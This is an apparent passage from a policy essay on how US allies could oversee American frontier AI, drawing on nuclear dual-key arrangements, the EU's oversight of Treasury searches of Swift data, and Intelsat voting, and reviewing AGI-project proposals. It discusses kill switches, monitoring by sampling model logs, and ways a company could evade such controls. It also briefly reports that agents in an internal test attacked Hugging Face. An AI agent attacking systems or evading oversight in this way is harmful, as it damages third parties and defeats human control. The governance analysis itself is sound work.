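The ally would still control only the site on its own territory. The company could run the same model in Virginia unless every other readable copy had been deleted, and the ally could not prove that. By contrast, a government that refused consent to launch a Thor missile knew that the missile would not be launched from the United States instead.

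*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also describes a way to involve an ally every time a model is used. A language model passes text through a series of layers and can't produce an answer if one is missing. An internationally monitored data centre could run a single crucial layer while the company ran the rest wherever it liked. That layer would be a real second key, because the company would need it for every use. This would also cost less than supervising the whole model.

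It would work badly at a distance, however, because the model produces its answer one token at a time and each token would have to go through the ally's layer. If a round trip across the Atlantic took a tenth of a second, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes longer. The monitored centre would therefore have to be near the rest of the model, either as an allied room inside an American data centre or as an American data centre in Europe. The company built the whole model, so it would also have to give up its copy of the missing layer and not train a substitute. It could probably train one from recordings of the layer's inputs and outputs.

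These methods would all make it harder to cheat secretly. To get round them, the company would have to keep a hidden copy, tamper with guarded machines or train a replacement, and each of these involves employees who might talk. An ally that trusts Washington not to go that far would benefit from the methods, though a promise could also be enough for it, while a less trusting ally would still be exposed.

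### How long a veto would matter

Even a perfect lock on one model loses its value once somebody else's model can do the same things. No government holds a key to open-weight models, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

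Suppose a company is ready to release a model on 1 September and the allies refuse consent. If the usual gap holds, anyone could have an equally capable model by about 1 January, or by 1 April at the upper end of the institute's range. If the allies take a month to decide, the refusal itself adds only three to six months of delay. Theft of the weights would end the delay at once. But a refusal might lengthen the gap somewhat, because competitors cannot question an unreleased model and train on its answers. Both estimates come from tests, and a model that matches another on tests may do worse in practice.

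Other American companies would close the gap much sooner. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 came out in the same week, so a veto over only one of them would have sent most customers to the other.

The Thor agreement took 18 months to negotiate, about four times as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier. If allies bargained separately over each model, the model would be ordinary by the time they got their key. A standing right over each new frontier model from every leading American developer would be useful for as long as those developers kept their lead. But that is far more than Britain asked for in 1958, and more than any American government is likely to grant.

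A four-month delay can still be useful because it gives defenders a head start, as Glasswing did. But defenders can easily lose most of that time. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 three months after the model's release, so by Epoch's estimate the agency had about one month left.

The veto would do least for an ally worried about American use of the model, for example to spy on its networks. After four months, an American agency could run an equally capable open-weight model on its own computers. The agency would not need an allied key and would probably not have to tell anyone.

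### Holding the computing power instead

Computing power may be a better thing to lock than the file. The weights are useless without chips, electricity and a building, and a company cannot copy any of these. A data centre therefore meets the condition of custody that made a second key possible for Thor. Kahn and Horowitz base their case against the nuclear comparison on the difficulty of controlling who has the technology, but that difficulty is much smaller for a building full of chips than for a file.

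Running AI models at scale requires many advanced chips. A thief with the weights and a few machines could run some agents, but not enough to serve a continent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a main incentive for governments to join international arrangements should be access to these chips, which are needed both to train frontier models and to run them at scale. One of its scenarios is a joint project between the United States and its allies. If allies hosted a large share of the computing power behind American models, they could switch that share off. MacAskill's plan also includes kill switches in the project's data centres that the leaders of all founding members could use.

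How much an ally could achieve by closing a data centre depends on how much spare capacity the Americans have. If American data centres were full, closing one in Norway or Britain would immediately force the AI company using it to cut off customers or postpone training. Such a loss would have hurt in April 2026, when the White House was already worried about capacity. If there were spare capacity, the company would move the work elsewhere within hours.

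Controlling computing power also fails to stop small but harmful uses. A few agents running on a modest number of rented chips might be enough to attack a hospital's network. And as algorithms improve, the same capability needs less computing power every year, so controlling a given data centre gives less control over that capability.

The switch would also be much cruder than the British key, which could stop one missile without affecting anything else. A government that cut the power to a data centre would stop every service running there, including any that its own hospitals relied on. It would also have to be willing to do this openly, in front of the Americans, as Italy would if it closed its airspace to stop a mission from Aviano.

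## European overseers of American searches in private payment records

Since 2010 Europeans have had some control over an American counter-terrorism programme in which US Treasury analysts search records of international bank payments. An overseer appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, helps to check the searches and can block them. This is finer control than that of a government that can only cut the power to a data centre and has no say in what the machines do while they run. The programme lacks most of the conditions on which nuclear consultation depends. Analysts search the records about 40 times on an average working day, the records come from a private company that sells a service to banks, and they are files that anyone with access could copy.

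### Secret access, 2001 to 2006

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (Swift) is a Belgian cooperative that carries banks' messages about payments. The US Treasury started its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Swift, the Treasury obtained the company's data by administrative subpoena, which a government department can issue without first asking a judge.

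The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) explains that until the end of 2009 Swift kept its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. The American orders could therefore cover records of payments between two European banks.

American newspapers revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. In its defence, the US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP)* said that the central banks that supervise Swift, including the National Bank of Belgium, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, knew of the company's part in it and of the safeguards. If they knew before the newspapers did, some allied officials had been informed for years, but they supervised a payment network and were badly placed to object on behalf of the people whose payments Washington could search. The International Commission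 of Jurists' *EU Parliament demands greater transparency in data exchange with the US* reports that the European Parliament passed a resolution demanding more transparency, after the EU's data protection supervisor had given an opinion on the European Central Bank's role.

### The rejected deal of February 2010

On 1 January 2010 Swift split its system into a European and an American zone. The old subpoenas no longer reached data stored only in Europe, so the Americans needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting it.

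EU governments approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a share in such decisions. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2010, before the Parliament had voted, according to *SWIFT data transfers*, a press release from the Parliament's Greens/EFA group. The Parliament rejected it that month, and the EU's Council of Ministers then had to end its provisional application "forthwith", in a text published in Statewatch's *EU-USA*. Abrams wrote in *New U.S.-EU Agreement on Tracking Terrorist Financing Possible by Summer* that the vote had effectively eliminated the programme. That probably overstates the effect, because the Treasury could still subpoena messages stored in the United States.

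The Parliament accepted a revised agreement on 8 July, due to take effect on 1 August, according to Swift's *EU reaches political accord on EU-US Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Agreement* (2010). The Parliament could hold out for better terms because the Americans wanted payment records stored in Europe. Without Swift's technical change a few weeks earlier, it would have had much less bargaining power.

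### From request to result

The text in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) sets up two separate checks, one on the data that the Treasury receives and one on each search:

1. The Treasury sends Swift a request for certain categories of messages. It must show why it needs them, keep the request as narrow as possible and leave out the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary payments in euros.
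2. Europol, the EU's police agency, gets a copy at the same time and checks that the request meets these conditions. Once Europol confirms this, the request is binding in the EU as well as in the United States.
3. Swift sends the data. The Treasury must keep it apart from all other databases, make no copies except backups, and delete within five years whatever its analysts have not extracted.
4. An analyst who wants to search the data must already have evidence linking the person to terrorism or its financing, and the system logs that reason with the search.
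5. Independent overseers can review any search, as it happens or afterwards, ask for more justification, and block it.
6. Delegations from both sides regularly review the whole arrangement, including a random sample of searches.

The agreement also forbids data mining and automated profiling, so a person has to begin every search with a particular suspect in mind.

The United States must agree to the Commission's choice of overseer and give that person a security clearance. In return, the EU has a remedy that NATO allies lack, because it can suspend the agreement immediately if the Americans break it, or end it for any reason with six months' notice.

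One clause requires the Treasury to get the consent of an EU citizen's or resident's government before passing information about that person to a country outside the EU, unless there is an immediate and serious threat to public security. This exception resembles the words "time and circumstances permitting" in the Athens guidelines, except that the Treasury must then inform the government as soon as it can. The clause also lets the Treasury rely on existing protocols with the member state instead of asking each time. It did so for all 132 reports that it sent to countries outside the EU in the three years to November 2021, and it told the Commission's reviewers that it had never needed the exception.

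### 29,807 searches

The Commission's 2022 report covers December 2018 to November 2021, when analysts made 29,807 searches and the overseers checked all of them. They questioned 697 (about one in 43) and blocked 114 (about one in 260) because the search terms were too broad. They did most checks during the search and the rest within one working day. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished. Swift appoints three full-time overseers and the Commission one.

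These figures are good evidence that the overseers use their powers, but weaker evidence that they prevent abuse, because the blocked searches seem to have been careless and an analyst could presumably try again with narrower terms. The overseers' main effect may be to deter analysts from attempting some searches, since the analysts know someone will read their reasons.

The overseers apply the same standard to European requests. EU governments and Europol asked the Treasury to search on their behalf 508 times in the three years. In 44 of those cases the Treasury did not run the search because the request had not shown a sufficient link to terrorism.

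The joint review adds less assurance than the daily checks. Its members examined 20 searches and found nothing wrong, but a random sample of 20 would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the 114 searches the overseers had blocked.

Overseers of searches would miss some mistakes. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had kept data past the five-year limit because staff had accidentally saved it while moving files to new storage. The Treasury told the independent auditors Swift employs, who watched the deletion a week later. Nobody could have searched the data, so it could not have appeared in the overseers' logs.

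### Bulk data, Europol and secrecy

Critics of the programme object first to its scale. The Treasury receives whole categories of messages, about a month's worth at a time, and nearly all of them concern people nobody suspects. The Treasury replies that analysts see only what a justified search turns up, and that overly wide searches are useless to them anyway. It also reviews the categories, and in its evaluation for 2019 and 2020 it recommended dropping three jurisdictions and two types of message, though it added three other jurisdictions. The total volume still rose slightly. Outsiders cannot judge whether that volume is proportionate, because the Treasury keeps the figure secret so that terrorists cannot work out which kinds of payment to avoid.

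Europeans have discussed a more targeted alternative, in which the EU would search the data itself, and the Americans promised in the agreement to help with it. Dodman and Malmstrom, in *An EU Terrorist Finance Tracking System*, trace the idea to the negotiations of 2010. The EU dropped it in 2013 because of its cost and its effect on privacy, then took it up again in 2016 after terrorist attacks in Europe.

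Europol has a reason to approve American requests because it benefits from the searches. Almost half of the resulting leads go to Europol, and Agence Europe reports that the programme gave EU member states more than 58,000 leads from 2019 to 2021. Europol also runs campaigns to encourage national police forces to use the programme. In the three years covered by the latest review, Europol confirmed all 33 American requests, nearly always within a day or two, without asking for further information.

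The Commission answers that a police agency has the knowledge to judge whether a threat justifies a request, and that Europol's data protection officer advises on each one. It adds that the Treasury's supporting documents, which average 136 pages, have improved because Europol asked for more. Better documents could explain why Europol no longer refuses any requests, but so could its interest in the leads. The Commission seems to see the problem, since it insists that Europol's cooperation with the Americans on threats must stay separate from its checks on their requests. A body with no use for the leads, advised by some of Europol's experts, would have been a more convincing choice.

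The objection that the reviews are secret is harder to answer. The European reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements that expose them to criminal penalties, and they could read some documents only at the Treasury. The Treasury read their report before publication to remove classified information. The reviewers say that these restrictions did not hamper them and that they reported every problem they found. According to the European Commission's earlier *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2019), the delegation visited the overseers' facility and watched analysts search. In 2022 the Commission's members skipped both because most of them had been there before. Members of the public cannot ask whether the Treasury holds their data. They can ask whether it has respected their data rights, but nobody had done so by the end of 2021.

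### Access by another route

In 2013 the press reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been tapping into Swift's data directly. If this was true, the logs and overseers covered only one of the ways Americans used the records. Greens/EFA's *NSA/SWIFT scandal* argued that the interception made "a mockery" of the agreement. In October the Parliament called for an on-site technical investigation and for the EU to suspend the agreement, which, as Out-Law noted, the Parliament could not do itself.

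The Commission could have acted on the Parliament's call but kept the agreement. Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances* reports that the Commission relied on American assurances and on a study of the programme's value, which credited the programme with helping to investigate the Boston marathon bombing and threats to the London Olympics. At the 2022 review, the Treasury repeated that no American agency had collected Swift's data in the EU outside the agreement. The overseers cannot verify that statement because they see only the Treasury's searches.

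A right to suspend the programme is therefore useful only if its holder is willing to use it. The European Parliament used its veto in 2010, before European police had come to value the programme in its new form. In 2013, the decision on whether to suspend it lay with officials who wanted to keep receiving the leads.

American oversight of the programme has since weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in Washington, had reviewed it and found in 2020 that it protected privacy appropriately. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members, as García Hermida-Van Der Walle (2025) reminded the Commission in *Consequences of the Trump administration for data protection and privacy*. Sorel, Pimpie and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Suspension of US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigations* that the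 board could not open new investigations until it had replacements. Washington could not remove the Commission's overseer in that way without breaking the agreement, which is a good reason for allies to want an overseer of their own.

The agreement renews automatically every year unless one side gives notice, and neither is known to have done so. The two sides planned the next joint review for early 2024, but the Commission does not seem to have published a report on it, so the figures for 2018 to 2021 are the latest.

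### Reading samples of a model's logs

Nobody designed these arrangements with AI in mind, and the preamble states that the agreement sets no precedent for handling any other form of data, so any lesson for frontier models is an inference. The example does show that allies can oversee something in constant use by checking uses as they accumulate instead of approving each one beforehand.

The four European overseers check every American search of the payment records, and each handles about 200 a month. Overseers could not check every exchange between NATO and OpenAI's models. NATO's use could reach 300 billion tokens a month, or 100 million exchanges of 3,000 tokens each, and reading them all at the same pace would take nearly half a million people.

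A random sample is more practical. If a fraction p of all uses breaks the rules, the chance that n randomly chosen records include no violation is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, a reviewer needs about 3 ÷ p records. That means 300 records if one use in a hundred breaks the rules, 3,000 if one in a thousand does, and 3 million if one in a million does. The required sample hardly depends on the total number of uses, so a small allied team could find out whether an American agency habitually misused a model, but it would almost certainly miss a single dangerous use.

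Europeans did not allow automated filtering in the Treasury's searches, but overseers of AI could hardly find rare cases without a program that searched all the records and passed suspicious ones to a person. The allies would want a say in what the program looked for. They would also have to read a random sample of the records it did not flag, to estimate how many suspicious ones it missed.

Allied officials who read ordinary users' conversations with AI would be conducting surveillance themselves, and Americans would object as strongly as Europeans did in 2006. The European overseers of the Treasury's searches avoid most of this problem because they judge an analyst's reason for searching. The method therefore suits government use of AI, where an official can record a reason for each task, much better than public use.

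### Blocking kinds of use

When an overseer blocks a Treasury search, the analyst loses some time, but Swift loses no money because it does not depend on those searches for income. A commercial AI service handles too many requests for an overseer to block them one by one, so the overseer would have to block a whole kind of use, such as testing other people's networks for weaknesses. That would stop defenders as well as attackers, and the company would lose their business. The damage would be smaller if a block lapsed after two days unless the government and the allies confirmed it.

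Europol's monthly check may be the better model for allied consultation on AI. It covers categories of data and takes a day or two, a pace governments can manage. An allied body could check each month which agencies and customers could use a model's most dangerous abilities, and whether their stated purposes met agreed criteria. But the body should not also be the main recipient of what the model finds. An allied cyber agency that relied on an American model to find flaws in its own software would be in the same position as Europol.

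Similar oversight of AI would work only for a use with a purpose as narrow as the Treasury's. The Treasury's overseers can tell whether a search is allowed because the agreement defines terrorism and permits searches for nothing else. A general model has no single purpose, so an ally would do better to seek oversight of one American use at a time, starting with those in which both sides want the same result. Washington might accept an allied overseer for a model that helped track terrorists, but it would be unlikely to accept one for a model that its intelligence agencies used to spy on foreign networks, where allies would most want oversight.

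### What would bring the Americans to agree

The EU obtained its overseer in exchange for data. American agencies may need nothing comparable from allies to run an American model in American data centres, but they may want allied information for the model to work on. An ally could supply intelligence, police records or satellite images on condition that the Americans log each use and let an allied official inspect the log. The ally could then oversee how its data is used without having any claim to the model.

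The EU is already bargaining in a similar way. According to the Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*, the US Department of Homeland Security wants access to European databases of fingerprints and other biometric data for border control. In return, the EU is asking for limits on bulk collection, human oversight of automated decisions and access to American databases. Such conditions could cover decisions about Europeans, which a European government has most reason to care about, but they would not cover the American government's other uses of AI.

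An on-site overseer would also need to understand the work. Since 2013 the Commission's overseer has received quarterly briefings on how terrorists raise money, because an overseer can't judge an analyst's reason for a search without knowing what the analyst is looking for. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would need similar briefings, and an allied government would want its own staff among those evaluators.

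It is less clear who should appoint the other overseers. Swift could appoint people to monitor the Treasury without offending a customer. An AI company that monitored the Pentagon would be monitoring a buyer, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the risk of that. If the company's own use of AI were under review, its appointees would be checking their employer. Overseers appointed by allies would be more independent in both cases, but that would also make them less welcome.

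### Agents and work inside the company

The Treasury can run a search before anyone has approved it because the search itself changes nothing outside the building. The overseers have up to a working day to object, and the results are not released during that time. A model that answers questions or writes reports for officials could work the same way, at least when the matter can wait a day.

Overseers have nothing to hold back when an agent acts by itself, because they read that it has entered a government portal only after it has done so. A program would have to pause the agent before certain kinds of action, such as using someone else's password, and the overseers' job would be to set the program's rules and examine its failures.

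Overseers of an AI company would also have to monitor the right systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so an overseer who read only the logs of the public service would have missed the attack. The NSA reports suggested a similar weakness in the Swift agreement, whose overseers could closely watch the one authorised route to the data but could not see any others. An AI company's models can be used in many places, including training runs, staff use and copies made for testing. Allies would need auditors who could look for unlisted copies of the weights, and even Swift's auditors learned that the Treasury had forgotten to delete some data only because the Treasury told them.

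## Allied votes in Intelsat, a commercial satellite system

The European overseers of the Treasury's searches can block a search, but Europe owns no part of the system and has no vote on its design or budget. In the 1960s the United States also led in communications satellites, but there it gave its allies shares and votes in the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which governments founded in 1964. Intelsat sold telephone and television links around the world, and a private American company managed its satellites. In the same years NATO debated joint ownership of nuclear weapons but never achieved it. Some writers on AI now propose developing AGI as Intelsat developed satellites.

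### Why the United States shared its satellites

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a system that served developing countries would also bring them American television and influence.

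Without government action, AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, would probably have owned the system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky. These needed expensive ground stations, and most paying traffic was between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries. The American military preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and can work with simple, portable stations.

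Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) through a 1962 act. According to Comsat (1978), it was formed on 1 February 1963 as a privately owned company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies, including AT&T, could hold half of its shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six of the fifteen directors, and the US president appointed the other three.

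The United States committed itself to a shared system before asking any ally. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but found that their technology was not good enough. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

### Votes in proportion to money

Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the first agreement as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each government either signed the financial part itself or named a public or private telecommunications body to sign for it. Comsat signed for the United States. Each signatory paid a percentage of the costs, which the negotiators estimated at $200 million. This percentage, called its quota, was also its share of the satellites and its number of votes on the governing committee.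 A signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for its own seat, but smaller signatories could combine their quotas to get one.

The quotas followed expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. The negotiators also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which inflated the American share.

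Comsat therefore both cast the American votes and managed the system for all the owners under the committee's general policies. The committee had to approve Comsat's management fee and any contract worth more than $500,000. When bids were equally good, Comsat was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly according to their quotas.

The committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so Comsat, the largest voter, could win any such vote alone. It could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes between them. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, launches and the price of using the system, the votes in favour had to exceed Comsat's total by at least 12.5.

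### A vote that Washington could not carry alone

Suppose that in 1965 Comsat wanted the committee to choose a particular type of satellite for global coverage. It had 60.1 votes and needed a total of 72.6.

- Comsat alone had 60.1, which was 12.5 too few.
- Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. With their support Comsat reached 68.6, still 4 short.
- Comsat therefore needed at least 4 votes from Europe.

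The other members had 39.9 votes in total, so they could not choose a satellite without Comsat either.

If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin for this choice fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Comsat then needed 68.6 votes, exactly the number it held together with Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay the American choice by two months, but could stop it only if one of those three countries joined them. The same rule applied to early budgets, contracts and launches. It did not apply to the price of using the satellites or to Comsat's fee, so the Europeans, with about 31 votes, could block a decision on these indefinitely if they stayed together.

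As Intelsat grew, both the American majority and the Europeans' power to block decisions shrank. New members could bring in up to 17 per cent, and everyone else's quota fell in proportion. MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (Taking 17 per cent off 60.1 leaves 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61, but the same reasoning applies.) At 50.5 per cent, the other members would have had 49.5 votes, of which the original Europeans would have kept about 26. Comsat could then have found the extra 12.5 votes it needed without any of them.

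Members took most decisions unanimously. The voting thresholds probably mattered mainly in the bargaining beforehand, when Comsat had to know which objections it could ignore.

### The renegotiation that ended the American majority

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The committee had to report on a permanent arrangement by 1 January 1969, and Washington had to call a conference within three months of the report. The parties hoped to have the new rules in force by the start of 1970. The conference opened in February 1969 and met again in 1970, when Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late. By Comsat's count, 54 nations had approved it.

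The old rules had no expiry date and stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so a deadlock would have preserved the American majority.

Under the definitive agreement of Intelsat (1971), a member's investment share followed its actual use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If the board could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance needed one of two majorities:

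- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them; or
- all the governors except three, however many votes they had.

On a board of 20 with the American governor at the 40 per cent limit, Washington needed three other governors with at least 26.7 per cent between them to pass a proposal. It could normally block one alone, because the remaining 60 per cent was less than two-thirds. But 17 governors could overrule it by the second route, so it needed three others to be sure of a veto. The agreement also set up two larger bodies that gave each member one vote, though these mostly dealt with general policy and rules. Comsat handed management over to Intelsat's own staff during a transition that lasted until 1979.

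By the time the allies got an equal voice on many matters, the Americans had already made the most important technical decisions. Intelsat had launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, using the geostationary satellites Washington wanted. MacAskill and Hadshar think the American negotiators knowingly gave up later influence in exchange for a quick agreement and control of the early choices.

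Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. The allies' votes never covered the American military's satellites, because the military built its own classified systems and the 1971 agreement excluded specialised services for military purposes. Those votes were therefore comparable to a say over civil nuclear reactors but not over nuclear weapons.

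### MacAskill and Hadshar's argument

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if governments want an international project to develop AGI, they should consider Intelsat alongside the models usually proposed, the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They do not claim that such a project is the right way to develop AGI, or that Intelsat is clearly superior to either of the other models. AGI, like satellites, would be mainly a commercial technology with large strategic effects. The United States shared satellite technology through Intelsat when it could have gone ahead alone, because sharing served its own aims. Weighted votes left it in charge, while the supermajority rules gave allies some influence. An interim agreement among a few countries took only two years from the act of Congress to the signature.

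They concede four differences between satellites and AGI and try to show that none is fatal.

The benefits of AGI could be far larger than those of Intelsat. Proponents of a similar arrangement for AGI think this makes agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth an enormous amount to an ally. But the United States would also have much more to lose by sharing, so the difference in scale could as easily prevent an agreement as produce one.

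AGI would matter far more to the military than Intelsat did. It could help with intelligence, cyber attacks, drones and weapons research, so Washington would be reluctant to share it and export law might forbid it. In reply, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and giving other members less access. The American export order of June 2026 weakens this reply, because it cut off foreigners' access to two models without exempting Five Eyes citizens.

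Governments had much more control over satellites than they have over AI. The American government paid for much of the early satellite research and had a monopoly on the rockets, while private companies lead AI development and own almost all the chips. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to security. They were right, at least in Washington, but in 2026 the government used orders and requests without becoming an owner.

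The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. In the 1960s it needed them to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. For AI it needs chips from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands. This dependence should get allies better terms, but MacAskill and Hadshar note that more evenly matched parties may also bargain for longer.

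A further difference seems to me less tractable than any of these four.

 

When Congress acted in 1962, AT&T had planned a global network but not built one, and the carriers received half of Comsat's shares. Taking a market from a company that has not yet entered it is far easier than taking one from the AI companies, which by 2026 already had working systems and hundreds of millions of users.

### MacAskill's design of 2026

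In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill bases a draft treaty on the comparison, while warning that many of the details are surely wrong. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would receive 10 per cent between them. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only governments would vote.

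Washington would have a majority of the votes and could decide most matters alone. MacAskill wants major decisions to require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include choosing the developer, limiting the values it trains into the model, deploying a model and releasing its weights. To deploy a model, Washington would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block deployment. This would give the other founders much more power than the Athens guidelines gave NATO's allies.

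The draft treaty in his appendix leaves out the founders' vote and requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could make the allied veto worthless. If no one but the founders had invested yet, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 percentage points of equity that carried votes, or 78 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. If the two-thirds referred to all equity, sold or unsold, Washington would need another 14.7 points and the eight allies would have only 15 between them, so any ally with more than a third of a point could block a deployment. Allies negotiating such a treaty would have to settle what the two-thirds is a fraction of before they argued about the size of their shares.

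MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States seizes the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leader would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them, though this would not restrain anyone who already had an unencrypted copy. He does not say how many leaders would have to agree to use a kill switch, and if one were enough, any single founder, such as New Zealand, could stop the project.

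Members would also have to stop training large models outside the project unless it gave permission. The proposed limit, which the project could change, is 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations per training run. Without this ban, a company could avoid an allied vote by training a similar model elsewhere.

MacAskill argues that Washington would have reason to join because the allies would share the cost, supply talent and guarantee chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets. He admits that many such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. If so, allies have reason to ask how much influence their 15 per cent share would buy. He estimates that the largest training run could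 cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would put their share at $150 billion.

### Belfield's partnership without votes

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the American government, its allies and the leading companies. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that built the F-35. Its partner countries fall into three tiers based on how much they pay, and their tier determines how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how early they get their aircraft.

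Belfield considers giving allies formal votes and thinks the usual voting systems would either produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions and notify or consult the others. Allies could object and, as a last resort, withdraw their money and resources. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. This is close to NATO's nuclear consultation, except that the allies would pay for part of the project.

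An ally would gain more access than influence. Belfield suggests the project could securely transfer a model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to foreign reactors. An ally with its own copy could keep its hospitals running if Washington ordered an American company to stop serving foreigners. But Washington would have to trust each licensee not to copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and its hesitation over British testers in 2026 suggests it would find this hard.

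Belfield ranks his proposed partnership above both a purely private project and a purely American government project on legitimacy, safety and several other qualities, but below both on feasibility. He proposes starting with a pilot project and expanding it if it works, which would at least let each side see how the other behaves before spending much. He acknowledges that the aircraft programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

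### Bostrom's proposal to sell shares to everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a model that does not require a new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. He would encourage even rival powers to buy, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Existing property law would protect the investors, and wealthy and powerful people in many countries would have a personal interest in defending that law.

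He compares this with an Intelsat for AGI. Companies already exist and need no treaty, and private investors could supply money that governments might struggle to find. AI companies would also prefer this arrangement to working as contractors for an international project. But he grants that governments may see a joint public body as more legitimate, and that the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

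Owning part of a company need not bring much influence, however. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, carrying one vote, ten votes and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company issued 100 million shares in the first class, 10 million in the second and 1 million in the third. The third class would carry 1,000 million of the 1,200 million votes, or 83 per cent. An allied fund that bought 20 million ordinary shares would own 18 per cent of the company but have less than 2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, and suggests that Washington could offer shares with more votes to countries that cooperate with it. But American law already allows the government to block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, or to limit what foreign owners may vote on and what information they may see.

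Shareholders also do not normally vote on releasing a product. They elect directors, who can decide without asking them. The government can overrule the directors, and Bostrom wants it to keep the power to stop unsafe products. Amazon influenced the June order through its chief executive's conversation with officials, not through its shares in Anthropic.

Bostrom suggests making a seizure by the American government less tempting by spreading data centres over several countries and requiring regular signed messages from a group of those countries to keep the machines running. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed messages from at least four, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not. This solves the problem that MacAskill leaves open, as long as Washington agrees to install the system.

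### Owners, customers and fast machines

Co-ownership suits privately owned systems better than any other form of consultation, because it was designed for companies. Comsat was a private company that answered to its shareholders and, on listed matters, to a committee of foreign telecommunications bodies. An AI developer could work under a similar committee. The allies would then have a contract with the people who ran the system and would not depend on Washington to relay their views.

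It also suits a system that earns money. Intelsat's members were both its customers and its owners, so they could vote on the price they paid and received part of the income. Under the 1971 agreement, everyone who bought the same kind of service paid the same rate. The interim agreement allowed the committee to treat a member as having withdrawn only if that member had not paid its share, so Washington alone had no lawful way to cut off an ally. An equivalent treaty would have given allied users a much stronger claim in June 2026.

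But owners profit from a system's use. If an ally with a 10 per cent share of a project voted to block a lucrative but risky service, it would bear a tenth of the lost income. Europol has a similar conflict of interest over American requests for payment data. An allied government that wanted to restrain an AI project might do better with votes but no share of the profits.

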